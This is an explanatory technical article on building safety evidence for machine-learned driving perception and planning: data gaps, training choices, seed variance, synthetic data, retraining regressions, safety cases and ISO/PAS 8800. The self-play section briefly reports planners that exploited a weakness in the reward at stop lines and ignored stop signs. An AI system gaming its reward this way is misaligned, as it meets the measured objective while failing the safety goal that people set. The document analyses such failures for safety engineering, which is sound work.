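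or zero if the result is negative. Here *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, τ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is the most it might accelerate before responding. The rear car then brakes at *b<sub>r</sub>* or harder, while the front car brakes at *b<sub>f</sub>* at most. If both travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b<sub>r</sub>* = 4 m/s² and *b<sub>f</sub>* = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 40 metres.

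The rule applies equally to a familiar hatchback and to a lorry carrying a boat, so the team doesn't have to collect examples of following each one and can rely less on its data to show that the planner never follows too closely. But the team still needs evidence for the values in the formula. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the required gap rises to 59 metres, and the vehicle has to recognise the wet surface to apply the larger gap.

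The envelope also depends on perception. Some of the lidar labels described earlier would train the network to place the front car 2.5 metres too far ahead. A real gap of 39 metres would then be measured as 41.5 metres and pass the 40-metre check. If the network missed the car altogether, there would be no gap to check.

Waymo uses an independent layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it. The layer also uses AI, including reinforcement learning, so parts of it may need the same kind of evidence as the planner. In its descriptions of the layer, Waymo has not said how often it rejects a path or how many of those rejections were necessary. If the layer takes its list of objects from the same network as the planner, neither can account for a pedestrian missing from that list.

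Czarnecki describes a way to reduce this dependence. The research vehicle Autonomoose has a second perception path that uses lidar, without machine learning, to mark which parts of the surroundings are occupied. This path needs no training examples of wheelchairs or fallen trees, because it treats anything that reflects enough laser light as an obstacle. But the vehicle may therefore brake for something harmless, which Czarnecki's slides call the "plastic bag" problem. A classifier could tell bags from solid obstacles, but the team would then need data to show that it never mistakes a child for a bag.

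## How training methods and synthetic data change the result

Two teams that train on the same recordings can produce networks that differ considerably in safety. They may weight the examples or alter the images differently, stop training at different points, or use different random seeds. They may also add synthetic examples from a simulator or a generative model. A team cannot tell the effects of these choices from the dataset, so it has to measure them on each trained network.

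### Weighting the most dangerous cases

To make training account for how much harm an error would do, Abrecht and colleagues suggest two methods. Engineers can give each example *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* in the loss:

$$\hat{R}_w(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Developers can also oversample severe cases, which means showing them to the network more often than they occur on the road. Showing an image ten times has on average the same effect as giving it a weight of ten. But repeating a few images makes it easier for the network to memorise them, while a very large weight makes training erratic because one batch contains the heavily weighted image and the next does not.

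Either way, common cases lose influence. If 0.1% of examples are severe and each gets a weight of 100, they supply about 9% of the total weight, and the share of all other examples falls from 99.9% to 91%. For a detector, the cost can take the form of false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that a dim shape by the road is a person, and *w* the weight on examples that contain a person. With the usual loss for classification, the best output is no longer *p* but

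$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

If *p* is 10% and *w* is 10, the output rises to 53%. A detector with a threshold of 50% then reports every such shape, giving nine false alarms for each person it finds. The team could have made the same trade without retraining by lowering the threshold. Weighting improves on this only if it helps the network learn to tell people from shadows more accurately.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a planner developed at Waymo and trained with added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Its training also included artificially altered paths and switched off the imitation part of the loss for a random half of the examples. The planner drove far better in simulation than one trained only to imitate, but its paths were further from the human driver's on 10,000 ordinary recorded examples. Because several parts of the training changed,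 the comparison measures only their combined effect.

### Altered images and deliberate attacks

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored, darkened or blurred images, with the same labels. The network learns that the alteration should not change its answer, so engineers have to be sure that it shouldn't. Mirroring an image doesn't change whether it shows a pedestrian, but it reverses the direction of an arrow on the road. Darkened daytime images may help a detector at dusk, but they lack the glare of oncoming headlights and the image noise that cameras produce in the dark.

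Augmentation can also remove a shortcut. A planner that receives the car's past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down. This works on recordings because the human driver has already begun to brake. When the planner drives the car itself, nobody has begun to brake, so the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues therefore hid the past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the planner to use other cues.

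In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) describe a related shortcut in a driving network trained in a simulator. A car stopped at a red light almost always stays still in the next moment, so the network associates low speed with not accelerating and has trouble setting off again. They countered this by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which made it rely less on the measured speed. Image augmentation mattered less for their network than earlier studies had suggested.

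Adversarial training is a more demanding form of augmentation. For each image, the computer searches for the small change δ that most increases the loss, and then trains the network on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The limit ε keeps the change small, but networks can be very vulnerable to such changes without special training. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that ordinary classifiers are 0–10% accurate on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

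If the search for each change takes ten steps, this training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. It also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the network has to stop relying on fine patterns that an attacker could imitate. This could be especially harmful at night. Suppose a person in dark clothes differs from the background by 6 brightness levels out of 255, and ε allows changes of 8. The search can then erase the person, while the image is still labeled as containing one. A network trained this way may learn to ignore faint figures or to report people who are not there. It also gains no particular protection against larger changes, such as fog or a big sticker on a stop sign.

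### Same data, different random seed

A random seed is a number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks to classify photographs, using the same data, design and settings but different seeds. They then tested all 50 on ordinary images, on strongly degraded ones and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings:

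| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

On pixelated images, the networks differed more than 20 times as much as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on degraded ones. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that perform equally well on ordinary test data but differ in other conditions. Pretraining did not solve the problem. Among 30 larger networks that started from the same pretrained parameters, scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

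A medical example resembles a carmaker's switch to a different camera. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed only in the random starting values of their final training stage. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, the average standard deviation between training runs was 2.6 points under shift and 2.0 points without it. *WILDS* suggests the difference may be small because each training set came from several sources and the researchers chose between networks using data from another source. A driving team could copy this by recording in several cities and keeping one city for validation. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that accuracy under shift is largely predictable from accuracy without shift.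 But that study compared networks whose accuracy without shift varied widely, so the finding helps little in choosing between networks with almost the same score.

#### Evidence from driving

Driving networks can vary even more, because small differences in steering change what the car encounters next. Codevilla and colleagues trained one network 12 times with different seeds, and its success rate in dense simulated traffic varied by up to 42%. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) found that driving scores also changed when researchers repeated the training, or only the validation, with another seed.

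In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of several planners on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded traffic. Four versions of the planner Pluto had overall closed-loop scores between 89.3 and 90.3 out of 100. For individual types of scenario, the versions differed by at most about 2% in open-loop tests, but by more than 10% in some closed-loop tests. Scores also depended on when training stopped. One run had its best open-loop score after 24 passes through the data, but its best score in simulated traffic that reacts to the car after 18.

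Published comparisons often ignore this variation. *PRISM* (2026) trained the end-to-end planner VAD three times and obtained an average collision rate of 1.10% over three seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. If a new method has a rate of 0.9% in a single run, the improvement could easily be luck. Some results vary much less, as in *CLOVER* (2026), where three runs of the planner differed by less than 0.02 points on the NAVSIM benchmark. But similar scores on one fixed benchmark do not guarantee similar behaviour in other conditions, as the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues showed.

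#### Certifying one trained version

A test without failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate of the network tested, even if networks trained with other random seeds would fail at very different rates. But if the team retrains the network, even on the same data, it has to repeat the test. The team therefore has to store the exact parameters it tested and install those in the vehicle.

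To certify its training procedure instead, a team has to treat each training run as one trial. If ten out of ten runs pass the stress tests, up to 26% of future runs could still fail them, at 95% confidence. Showing that at least 95% of runs pass would take 59 runs without a failure, which is rarely affordable for a large network. Even a few runs are useful, though. If the released network passes a fog test that three of four other networks trained the same way fail, the data and training method do not reliably produce a network that can handle fog, and the next retrained version will probably lose that ability.

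### Why imitation drifts

Closed-loop tests by Naumann and colleagues suggested that recordings of human driving contain few examples of how to recover from a steering error. A planner trained only on such recordings therefore tends to make larger errors once it has drifted, which take it further off course.

Suppose the planner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it remains in situations familiar from the recordings. In the worst case, it never recovers after its first mistake. Over *T* steps, the expected number of steps spent off course is then at most

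$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

With ten decisions a second and one mistake in 10,000 decisions, this comes to about 18 steps in the first minute and 72 over two minutes, four times as many.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger. The network drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and the network trains on these corrections. The paper tests the method on steering a car in a racing game. If the car can recover from any mistake within *k* steps, the expected number of steps off course is about ε*kT*, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. With *k* = 5, the example gives 0.3 steps off course in one minute and 0.6 in two. Letting an unfinished network drift on a real road so that an expert can correct it would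 be dangerous.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later proved that the error from imitation alone can grow linearly with distance, rather than with its square, when the network is trained with the logarithmic loss function. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, uses the same parameters at every step, and learns from an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers' actions vary even in the same situation, and the paper shows that for such experts quadratic growth is in general unavoidable without further conditions.

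*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reached a more pessimistic result for continuous actions such as steering angles. It constructed systems in which the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the systems dampen disturbances by themselves. The proof assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. A carmaker knows how its own vehicle responds, but knows much less about how the drivers around it will respond. The paper also identified ways to limit the growth in error, such as committing to several actions at a time or learning from demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out. An expert who sometimes drives off-centre and then corrects may therefore provide more useful data than one who drives perfectly.

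#### What 30 million examples did not teach

The *ChauffeurNet* planner learned from about 30 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. It received a processed view of the scene from above, so it did not have to interpret camera images. Imitation alone was still not enough, as the planner sometimes got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street or hit it.

Bansal and colleagues then made artificial examples of mistakes. They shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these paths led through other cars or off the road, which gave the added penalties something to act on. The altered examples had only a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the planner would not learn to swerve. The researchers tested five versions in 20 simulated variations of each situation:

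| Training | Recovered after starting off course | Hit a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Never | About half the time |
| With altered paths | About half the time | About half the time |
| With altered paths and penalties | About half the time | About half the time |
| The same, with half the weight on imitation | Always | About half the time |
| The same, with imitation switched off for random examples | Always | 10% of the time |

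All five versions learned from the same recordings. None was best at everything, since the version in the last row approached a slow car from behind too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road in two cases. It was good enough to drive a real car, but the researchers did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software.

### Practising in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, the planner drives in a simulator and receives a reward for good driving and penalties for collisions or other errors. The training data therefore include the situations that its own mistakes lead to. In self-play, copies of the planner also control the other road users. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that self-play is attractive because the traffic improves along with the planner, which creates harder situations without anyone having to design them.

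The best-known example is Gigaflow (2025), which used very large-scale self-play and no recordings of human driving. *TerraZero* credits it with planners that cope well with changed conditions, but notes that it used only artificial maps and gave all road users the same physics, so a simulated pedestrian moved by the same rules as a car. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate physics, rewards and goals.

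Self-play reduces the need for recordings of human driving, but engineers then have to express good driving as a reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes planners trained without human data on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers were preparing to drive. The planners almost always turned from the correct lane and negotiated junctions without collisions in the scenarios built to test this. But they also ignored stop signs, exploited a weakness in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Human drivers may not give way as reliably as copies of the same planner. The planners also performed worse than Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks.

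*SPACeR* (2025) keeps the planner close to human behaviour by adding a reward for resembling a model trained on human driving. This makes the planner more predictable to people, but it again depends partly on recordings and can be affected by gaps in them.

Most self-play has used simplified scenes instead of camera images because simulators that render realistic images cannot run nearly as many environments at once as self-play needs (Yin et al., 2026, *Pictura*). *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combined self-play with DAgger to train end-to-end systems from images. Performance kept improving with more simulated experience, and the driving skills transferred to real recordings after light adaptation of the perception part. Covering new traffic situations this way mostly takes computing time. But the simulator can only produce the kinds of road user and behaviour that its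 designers included, and real images are still necessary to teach the system what a person in the dark looks like.

### Simulated and generated images

Synthetic data for perception come mainly from simulators and generative models. A simulator builds a three-dimensional scene and calculates what each sensor would record. It sets the position of every object, so the labels are exact and free. A generative model learns from real images or videos and produces new ones. A world model is a generative model that predicts how a scene continues, often based on the car's actions. GAIA-1, which Wayve published in 2023, is an early example for driving. World models can produce realistic texture and light, but their labels are less certain. If an engineer asks for a wheelchair user in fog, the model may produce something else, or nothing recognisable.

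Both kinds of image differ from real recordings. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in colour, motion blur, object positions, labels and how often things occur. Synthetic data are also much less likely to contain the unspecified details for which Abrecht and colleagues recommend real recordings, because a simulated street has only the litter, reflections and odd postures that someone put there.

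Engineers usually mix synthetic and real images. In 2016, Richter and colleagues found that a network trained on video game images and a third of CamVid, a set of a few hundred labelled images of real streets, labelled street scenes better than one trained on all of CamVid alone. This suggests that synthetic images can replace some labelling work, but the gain may be smaller for teams with far more labelled images.

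The ratio of synthetic to real images within each class matters more than the overall ratio. Imagine a dataset of 100,000 real images, of which 50 show wheelchair users. If the team adds 5,000 generated images of wheelchair users, less than 5% of the dataset is synthetic, but 99% of the images of wheelchair users are. The network may then learn to recognise the generator's texture instead of the wheelchair. The team can generate ordinary street scenes with the same tool, so that this texture no longer distinguishes images of wheelchair users. It can also vary colours, textures and lighting at random, a method called domain randomisation, so that the network can rely only on shape. The team should also compare several ratios, training with more than one random seed for each.

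### Bosch's procedure for filling gaps

Moustafa and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of Kassel, propose a procedure that starts from safety requirements and uses synthetic images both to find gaps and to fill them. Engineers first list the conditions in the operational design domain, such as time of day, weather and distance to the pedestrian, and set a performance target. They then generate test images for combinations of these conditions, with larger combinations only where safety depends on them. For each combination *o*, the network passes if its performance *s* reaches the target τ with high enough probability:

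$$P(s\ge\tau\mid o)\ge 1-\alpha$$

A combination can fail this check because it has too few test examples (a data gap) or because the detector performs too poorly on it (a performance gap). Suppose the detector has to find at least 95% of half-hidden children at night, and engineers want to be 95% sure that it does. If it finds all 20 in a test, the probability that it meets the target is only about 66%, assuming all detection rates were equally likely beforehand. This is a data gap, and finding 38 more children without a miss would close it. If the detector finds only 30 out of 40, the engineers have confirmed a performance gap.

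When engineers find a performance gap, they ask whether more examples could help. More examples can't help if the image doesn't contain enough information. Otherwise, the engineers generate training images for the combination of conditions that the network handles poorly, add them to the real data, retrain the network and test it again. They also revise the requirements when a test reveals a missing condition. The researchers want to combine this process with active learning, which selects images that the network is uncertain about. Active learning can find weaknesses that nobody listed, but it doesn't show which of them are dangerous.

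The procedure gives engineers a documented reason for every synthetic image, which helps them justify the dataset later. It is still a concept with no reported experiments, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The same software also generates both the test images and the training images, so the retrained network may pass because it has learned the peculiarities of that software. The team needs real images of half-hidden children at night to rule this out, even if it can collect only a few.

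### Training material or test evidence?

Synthetic images need much less justification in training than in testing, because a real test set can reveal whether they helped or harmed the detector. Even crude or unrealistic images are useful if the detector misses fewer people in that test after training on them. This check is weakest for the rarest classes. If a team has only 50 real wheelchair users in its data and uses 40 for training, the ten left for testing are too few to show anything but a very large improvement.

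When a team tests a detector only on synthetic images, it has to validate the simulator, because nothing else checks the result. Zhao and colleagues warn that matching overall failure rates is not enough. Suppose engineers recreate 1,000 recorded encounters in a simulator, and a detector misses 20 pedestrians in the recordings and 20 in the simulated copies. If 18 of the missed pedestrians are the same, the simulator reproduces the detector's real weaknesses. But if only one is the same, the simulator can't be used to predict which real encounters are dangerous, and a correction that works in simulation may do nothing on the road.

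The team has to repeat this comparison for each condition it wants to make claims about, since a simulator may reproduce sunshine well but wet asphalt badly. It also has to repeat the comparison after training the network on images from the same simulator, because the network will probably have improved more on simulated images than on real ones. The old comparison would then make the new network look safer than it is. A world model trained on the team's own recordings may also be unable to generate what those recordings lack.

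Engineers can restage a simulated failure on a test track or look for similar cases in their recordings, so even an unvalidated simulator can help them find weaknesses. A simulated success, however, is evidence of safety only to the extent that the team has validated the simulator for that situation.

### What retraining can break

After filling a gap, the team has to train the network again, and this can damage abilities it already had. The same parameters serve all situations. If training takes a small step of size η to reduce the loss on new examples, the loss on old examples changes by about

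$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Here each ∇*L* is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Both losses fall if the two directions are similar, but if they are opposed, the network gets worse at the old examples as it learns the new ones. Training on 5,000 images of fog alone could therefore make a detector less accurate in sunshine. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces this risk because training then also minimizes the old loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will stay as accurate in every situation.

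Training from scratch on the combined data does not avoid the problem, as the experiments with seeds show. Li, Liu and colleagues compared two versions of the planner planTF that differed only in their seed, using 1,118 simulated scenarios. Version A collided in 84 and version B in 73. Replacing A with B would look like progress, but the totals hide many changes:

| | B collides | B does not collide |
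|---|---|---|
| **A collides** | 38 | 46 |
| **A does not collide** | 35 | 999 |

The change would remove 46 collisions and introduce 35 new ones. This net reduction of 11 could be due to chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time if the versions were equally good. Two versions of Pluto had almost the same number of collisions, 42 and 43, but 39 scenarios led to a collision with only one of the two versions.

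The researchers also switched between the two planTF versions at every planning step. This reduced collisions to 65, but three of these occurred in scenarios that each version had handled safely on its own. A combination of networks therefore needs its own tests, even if each network has already been tested.

Abbaspour and colleagues expect their loop of relabelling and retraining to improve the network progressively. It may do so on average, but each new version needs evidence that it has not become worse where it matters. The most direct way to get this evidence is to run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and list every one that the old version passed and the new one fails. The scenarios should include all the failures that earlier versions had to correct, and a planner should be tested in closed loop.

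A rule that allows no new failures would block almost every release. In the planTF comparison, B collided in 3.4% of the scenarios that A handled safely, although neither version was designed to be better. Engineers can rerun each new failure with slightly different starting speeds and positions. If the collision disappears in most variations, the scenario was probably a close call for both versions. If it persists, the new version has lost an ability, and the team has to decide whether the loss is severe enough to stop the release.

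A fixed list of scenarios can only reveal the loss of abilities that somebody thought to test. Even if the new version passes all of 3,000 independent scenarios that the old version passed, it could still fail up to 0.1% of similar scenarios. It therefore also needs a random sample of ordinary driving, separate results for the riskiest conditions, and a repeat of the stress tests in which networks with equal scores can differ most. As with any test set used repeatedly, the team should replace part of the random sample from time to time.

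## Building the safety case from data, architecture and training evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. For a driving network, it must connect what the team knows about its recordings, labels, design, training runs and tests to a claim about the vehicle on the road. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 from a draft led by Koopman, calls for such an argument about the whole vehicle and requires an independent assessment of it. The standard lists topics the argument must address, including training data, but sets no failure rate that the vehicle must meet.

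### From a hazard to a claim about the dataset

A hypothetical robotaxi service operates day and night. Each vehicle has a camera-based pedestrian detector and a separate lidar channel, and brakes if either detects a person ahead. The hazard is that the vehicle does not slow down for someone on an unlit road.

Suppose the company decides to accept this at most once in 10 million km of night driving. Its recordings show a pedestrian in the vehicle's path, within braking distance, once every 1,000 km at night. The vehicle may therefore fail in at most one of 10,000 such encounters. If the lidar channel finds 99% of the people the camera detector misses, the detector itself may miss 1% (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). The rest of the argument concerns whether it meets that limit:

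| Claim | Support | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| One failure per 10 million km at night is acceptable | Company policy, comparison with human drivers | Judgement |
| This allows one failure in 10,000 encounters | A count of encounters, then division | Measurement and deduction |
| The camera detector may miss 1% of encounters | The lidar channel's 99% success rate on those misses | Deduction from a figure that needs measuring |
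| The test set needs 300 independent night encounters | The formula for a test without failures | Deduction |
| The data must vary in clothing, street lighting, distance and occlusion | Experts' analysis of the ODD | Judgement |
| The dataset meets its requirements | Counts, a label audit, a search for streets shared with the training set | Measurement |
| The design and training method are suitable | Comparisons with alternatives, using several random seeds | Measurement, then judgement |
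| The detector misses fewer than 1% of people | 300 encounters without a miss | Measurement and deduction |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | All of the above and a list of open doubts | Judgement |

The lidar figure is the hardest to support. To show that lidar finds 99% of the people the camera misses, the team needs about 300 independent camera misses, all of which lidar catches. If the camera misses 1% of people, collecting these misses takes 30,000 encounters, or 30 million km of night driving. Testing both channels together against the limit of one in 10,000 would take the same number of encounters. Splitting the requirement makes the camera detector easier to test but does not reduce the data needed for the claim about the vehicle. The team could instead stage encounters with dummies on a test track, but it would have to argue that the two channels fail together there as often as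 they do on the street.

Developers also need more than a good final score to justify their training choices. Abrecht and colleagues want them to explain why each design decision was sensible or necessary and to provide evidence about its possible negative effects. A team that gave night images more weight should therefore report how daytime misses and false alarms changed, as well as the improvement at night.

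Doubts about individual claims add up. If a safety case depends on ten claims and the team is 95% confident in each, the probability that all ten are true is about 60% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. A reviewer who sees ten well-supported claims may easily overestimate how well they support the conclusion.

### Fourteen doubts to answer

Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen "safety concerns", each a possible source of a functional insufficiency in a perception network. They can serve as a checklist for the safety case:

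| Group | Concern | A question about the night-time detector |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can specify the ODD in full | What does the word "night" leave out? |
| | The data do not cover the whole ODD | Which kinds of clothing and lighting have few examples? |
| | The world changes over time | Has the city replaced its street lamps since the recordings? |
| Data | Leakage | Do the training and test sets share streets or clips? |
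| | Poor labels | How many people in the dark did annotators overlook? |
| | Bias | Does the detector miss more children or wheelchair users? |
| | Domain mismatch | Do the camera and image processing match the vehicle's? |
| Network | Side effects of design and training choices | What got worse when night performance improved? |
| | Unreliable uncertainty estimates | Are nine in ten detections with 90% confidence correct after dark? |
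| | Brittleness | Does the box around a person flicker between frames? |
| | Incomprehensibility | Has the network learned to recognise people, or crossings where people usually stand? |
| Evaluation | Intended, specified and actual behaviour differ | Do the labelling rules leave out people the vehicle should brake for? |
| | Metrics ignore safety | Does a person 10 metres away count the same as one at 80 metres? |
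| | Behaviour in rare cases is unknown | What happens if someone is lying on the road? |

Abrecht and colleagues expanded an earlier list of nine concerns after feedback from engineers, adding two about design choices and about differences between intended and actual behaviour. They keep concerns separate from remedies because one remedy can address several concerns. Combining sensors, for example, can help with both brittleness and flickering detections.

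The list covers networks that learn from labelled examples and whose outputs do not affect their next inputs. An end-to-end planner needs more entries, such as drift into situations that its training recordings do not cover. The list also gives no rule for deciding when the team has answered a concern well enough. The earlier paper, with its shorter list of nine concerns, described this as an open question.

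### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a dataset

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in production vehicles. ISO can publish a PAS, or "publicly available specification", before there is enough agreement for a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 acknowledges in its introduction that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk are not possible, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. It therefore sets out principles for a safety argument that each project has to build itself.

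For data, it describes a lifecycle of six activities: setting requirements, designing the dataset, producing it, verifying it, validating it and maintaining it. Verification checks the dataset against its written requirements, while validation checks that it suits its intended use. A set of 10,000 correctly labelled night images could pass verification but fail validation if every image came from a brightly lit shopping street. The team also has to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement on the AI system, so a reviewer can see why it exists.

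ISO/PAS 8800 names nine safety properties of datasets. Abbaspour and colleagues turned them into a test of documentation and applied it to public driving datasets. In the table, "explicit" means that the publication documents evidence for the property, and "partial" means that it offers some evidence but not enough to audit:

| Property | Evidence they looked for | KITTI | nuScenes, Waymo Open Dataset and DAIR-V2X |
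|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling rules, quality checks or measured label errors | Partial | Partial |
| Completeness | Coverage targets or checks for missing metadata | Partial | Partial |
| Correctness | Evidence that the data match the real-world phenomenon | Explicit | Explicit |
| Independence | Rules for splitting the data and checks for overlap | Partial | None |
| Integrity | Protection against corruption and processing errors | Explicit | Explicit |
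| Representativeness | Comparison with the distribution in the ODD | Partial | Partial |
| Temporality | Plans for ageing data, drift and new versions | None | Partial |
| Traceability | Records that let others reconstruct how the data were used | Explicit | Explicit |
| Verifiability | Objective checks that a computer can run | Explicit | Explicit |

The datasets' documentation is strongest on what researchers need to reproduce one another's results, and weaker on the properties that determine whether a test score applies to the road. nuScenes lacks evidence that its training and test sets are independent, and their streets do overlap. But good documentation does not guarantee good data. KITTI has explicit evidence of correctness, although its original labels leave out many objects.

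A team can still use such a dataset for early training, as long as it produces its own evidence for the missing properties or keeps the dataset out of its final tests.

ISO/PAS 8800 is already due for replacement. ISO lists it as "to be revised", and on 7 October 2026 registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* as a project for a full International Standard. This part will contain general requirements, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. ISO began work on a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, in June 2026, so common guidance on how to measure these properties will not be available soon.

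### Looking for hazards in a dataset

ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for teams to analyse how defects in a dataset could violate a safety requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues describe four established methods that engineers can adapt for this analysis.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For the night-time detector, "no" might suggest a dataset without unlit roads, "less" one with too few people in dark clothes, and "wrong" one in which annotators drew boxes around reflections in wet asphalt. The team then asks what each defect could do to the vehicle and how the team would notice it. The guide words help people think of gaps that an attribute list leaves out, but the results depend on who takes part.

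Fault tree analysis starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. The vehicle hits a person only if the camera *and* the lidar channel miss them. The camera channel can fail because its training data had too few night images *or* missing labels, *or* because the current image is too dark to show the person. If annotators labelled both channels' training data by looking at camera images, they probably left the same people out of both. The missing labels then belong under both branches of the tree, and multiplying the two channels' failure rates would underestimate the risk.

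In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers examine each step of data collection and labelling for ways it could fail. This gives them specific problems to fix, but they can miss problems that arise from several steps together. They can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for those interactions, such as an automatic schedule releasing a retrained detector before the corrected night labels arrive. However, STPA tends to produce more scenarios than a team can investigate.

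These analyses tell the team which requirements it needs. They do not by themselves say how much data would satisfy them.

### Where does "at least 2,200 frames" come from?

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of a dataset requirement in which the real-world test set must contain at least 2,200 frames, but they do not derive the number. They explain that reviewers should check whether such a requirement is clear, feasible and traceable to a requirement on the AI system.

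A team can use statistics to derive a dataset requirement, but only after stating what it wants to claim. If the frames are independent and the network makes no errors on them, 2,200 frames support an upper limit of 0.14% on its failure rate. If they come from 22 clips of 100 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames in a clip, the limit is about 7%. If only 5% of the frames show night scenes, the limit for night scenes is 2.7% even when the frames are independent. Datasets that meet the same requirement can therefore support very different claims, and may not support the one the safety case needs.

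A requirement for the night-time detector could instead specify at least 300 randomly selected encounters with a pedestrian within braking distance after dark, each from a separate drive and none from a street in the training set. The number 300 follows from the 1% limit, and the other conditions make it reasonable to treat the encounters as independent and relevant. A reviewer can then dispute a specific assumption, which is not possible with only a frame count.

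In another of their examples, a precise requirement narrows the problem by limiting the dataset to pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden. A label of 70.0% passes and one of 70.1% fails. Such a test can confirm that the filtering software works, but annotators cannot judge occlusion to a tenth of a percentage point. More importantly, the vehicle will still meet people who are 80% hidden. If the team excludes them from the data, it has to explain in the safety case how the vehicle will avoid hitting them, perhaps by slowing down beside parked cars.

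### A worked example from BSI

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), gives a longer example that follows a stop-sign detector through one round of the process. A safety analysis of the vehicle sets a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers then use the camera's frame rate and the vehicle's speed and braking distance to derive a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Hawkins doesn't state the permitted number, so readers cannot check how the 95% follows from it.

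The example then combines the requirements on missed signs, false detections and position into a single requirement that the network's mean average precision be at least 0.90. But a detector that finds 90% of signs with no false alarms and never finds the other 10% has an average precision of 0.90 and still violates the 95% requirement. Hawkins notes that the team has to justify the threshold. The simplest approach would be to keep the original requirements and test each one separately.

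The data came from German roads, although the vehicle was meant for the UK. There were about 52,000 images with 43 classes of sign. The team checked them against five requirements:

- To ensure that all signs were ones found in the UK, it removed images of signs that were not. This could not add British signs missing from the German data, and German drivers see most signs on the right side of the road rather than the left.
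- To ensure that the images resembled those from the vehicle's camera, it relied on the recording camera having comparable performance and the same resolution. "Comparable" is a judgement.
- To make the boxes accurate, it trained the annotators and checked random samples of their work.
- To balance the classes, it merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs.
- To cover every viable combination of conditions, it generated images with more rain, fog and glare.

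The last requirement is much more demanding than it looks. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. That makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if each must occur with all 43 classes. Even if impossible combinations are excluded, 52,000 images might not contain an example of every remaining one.

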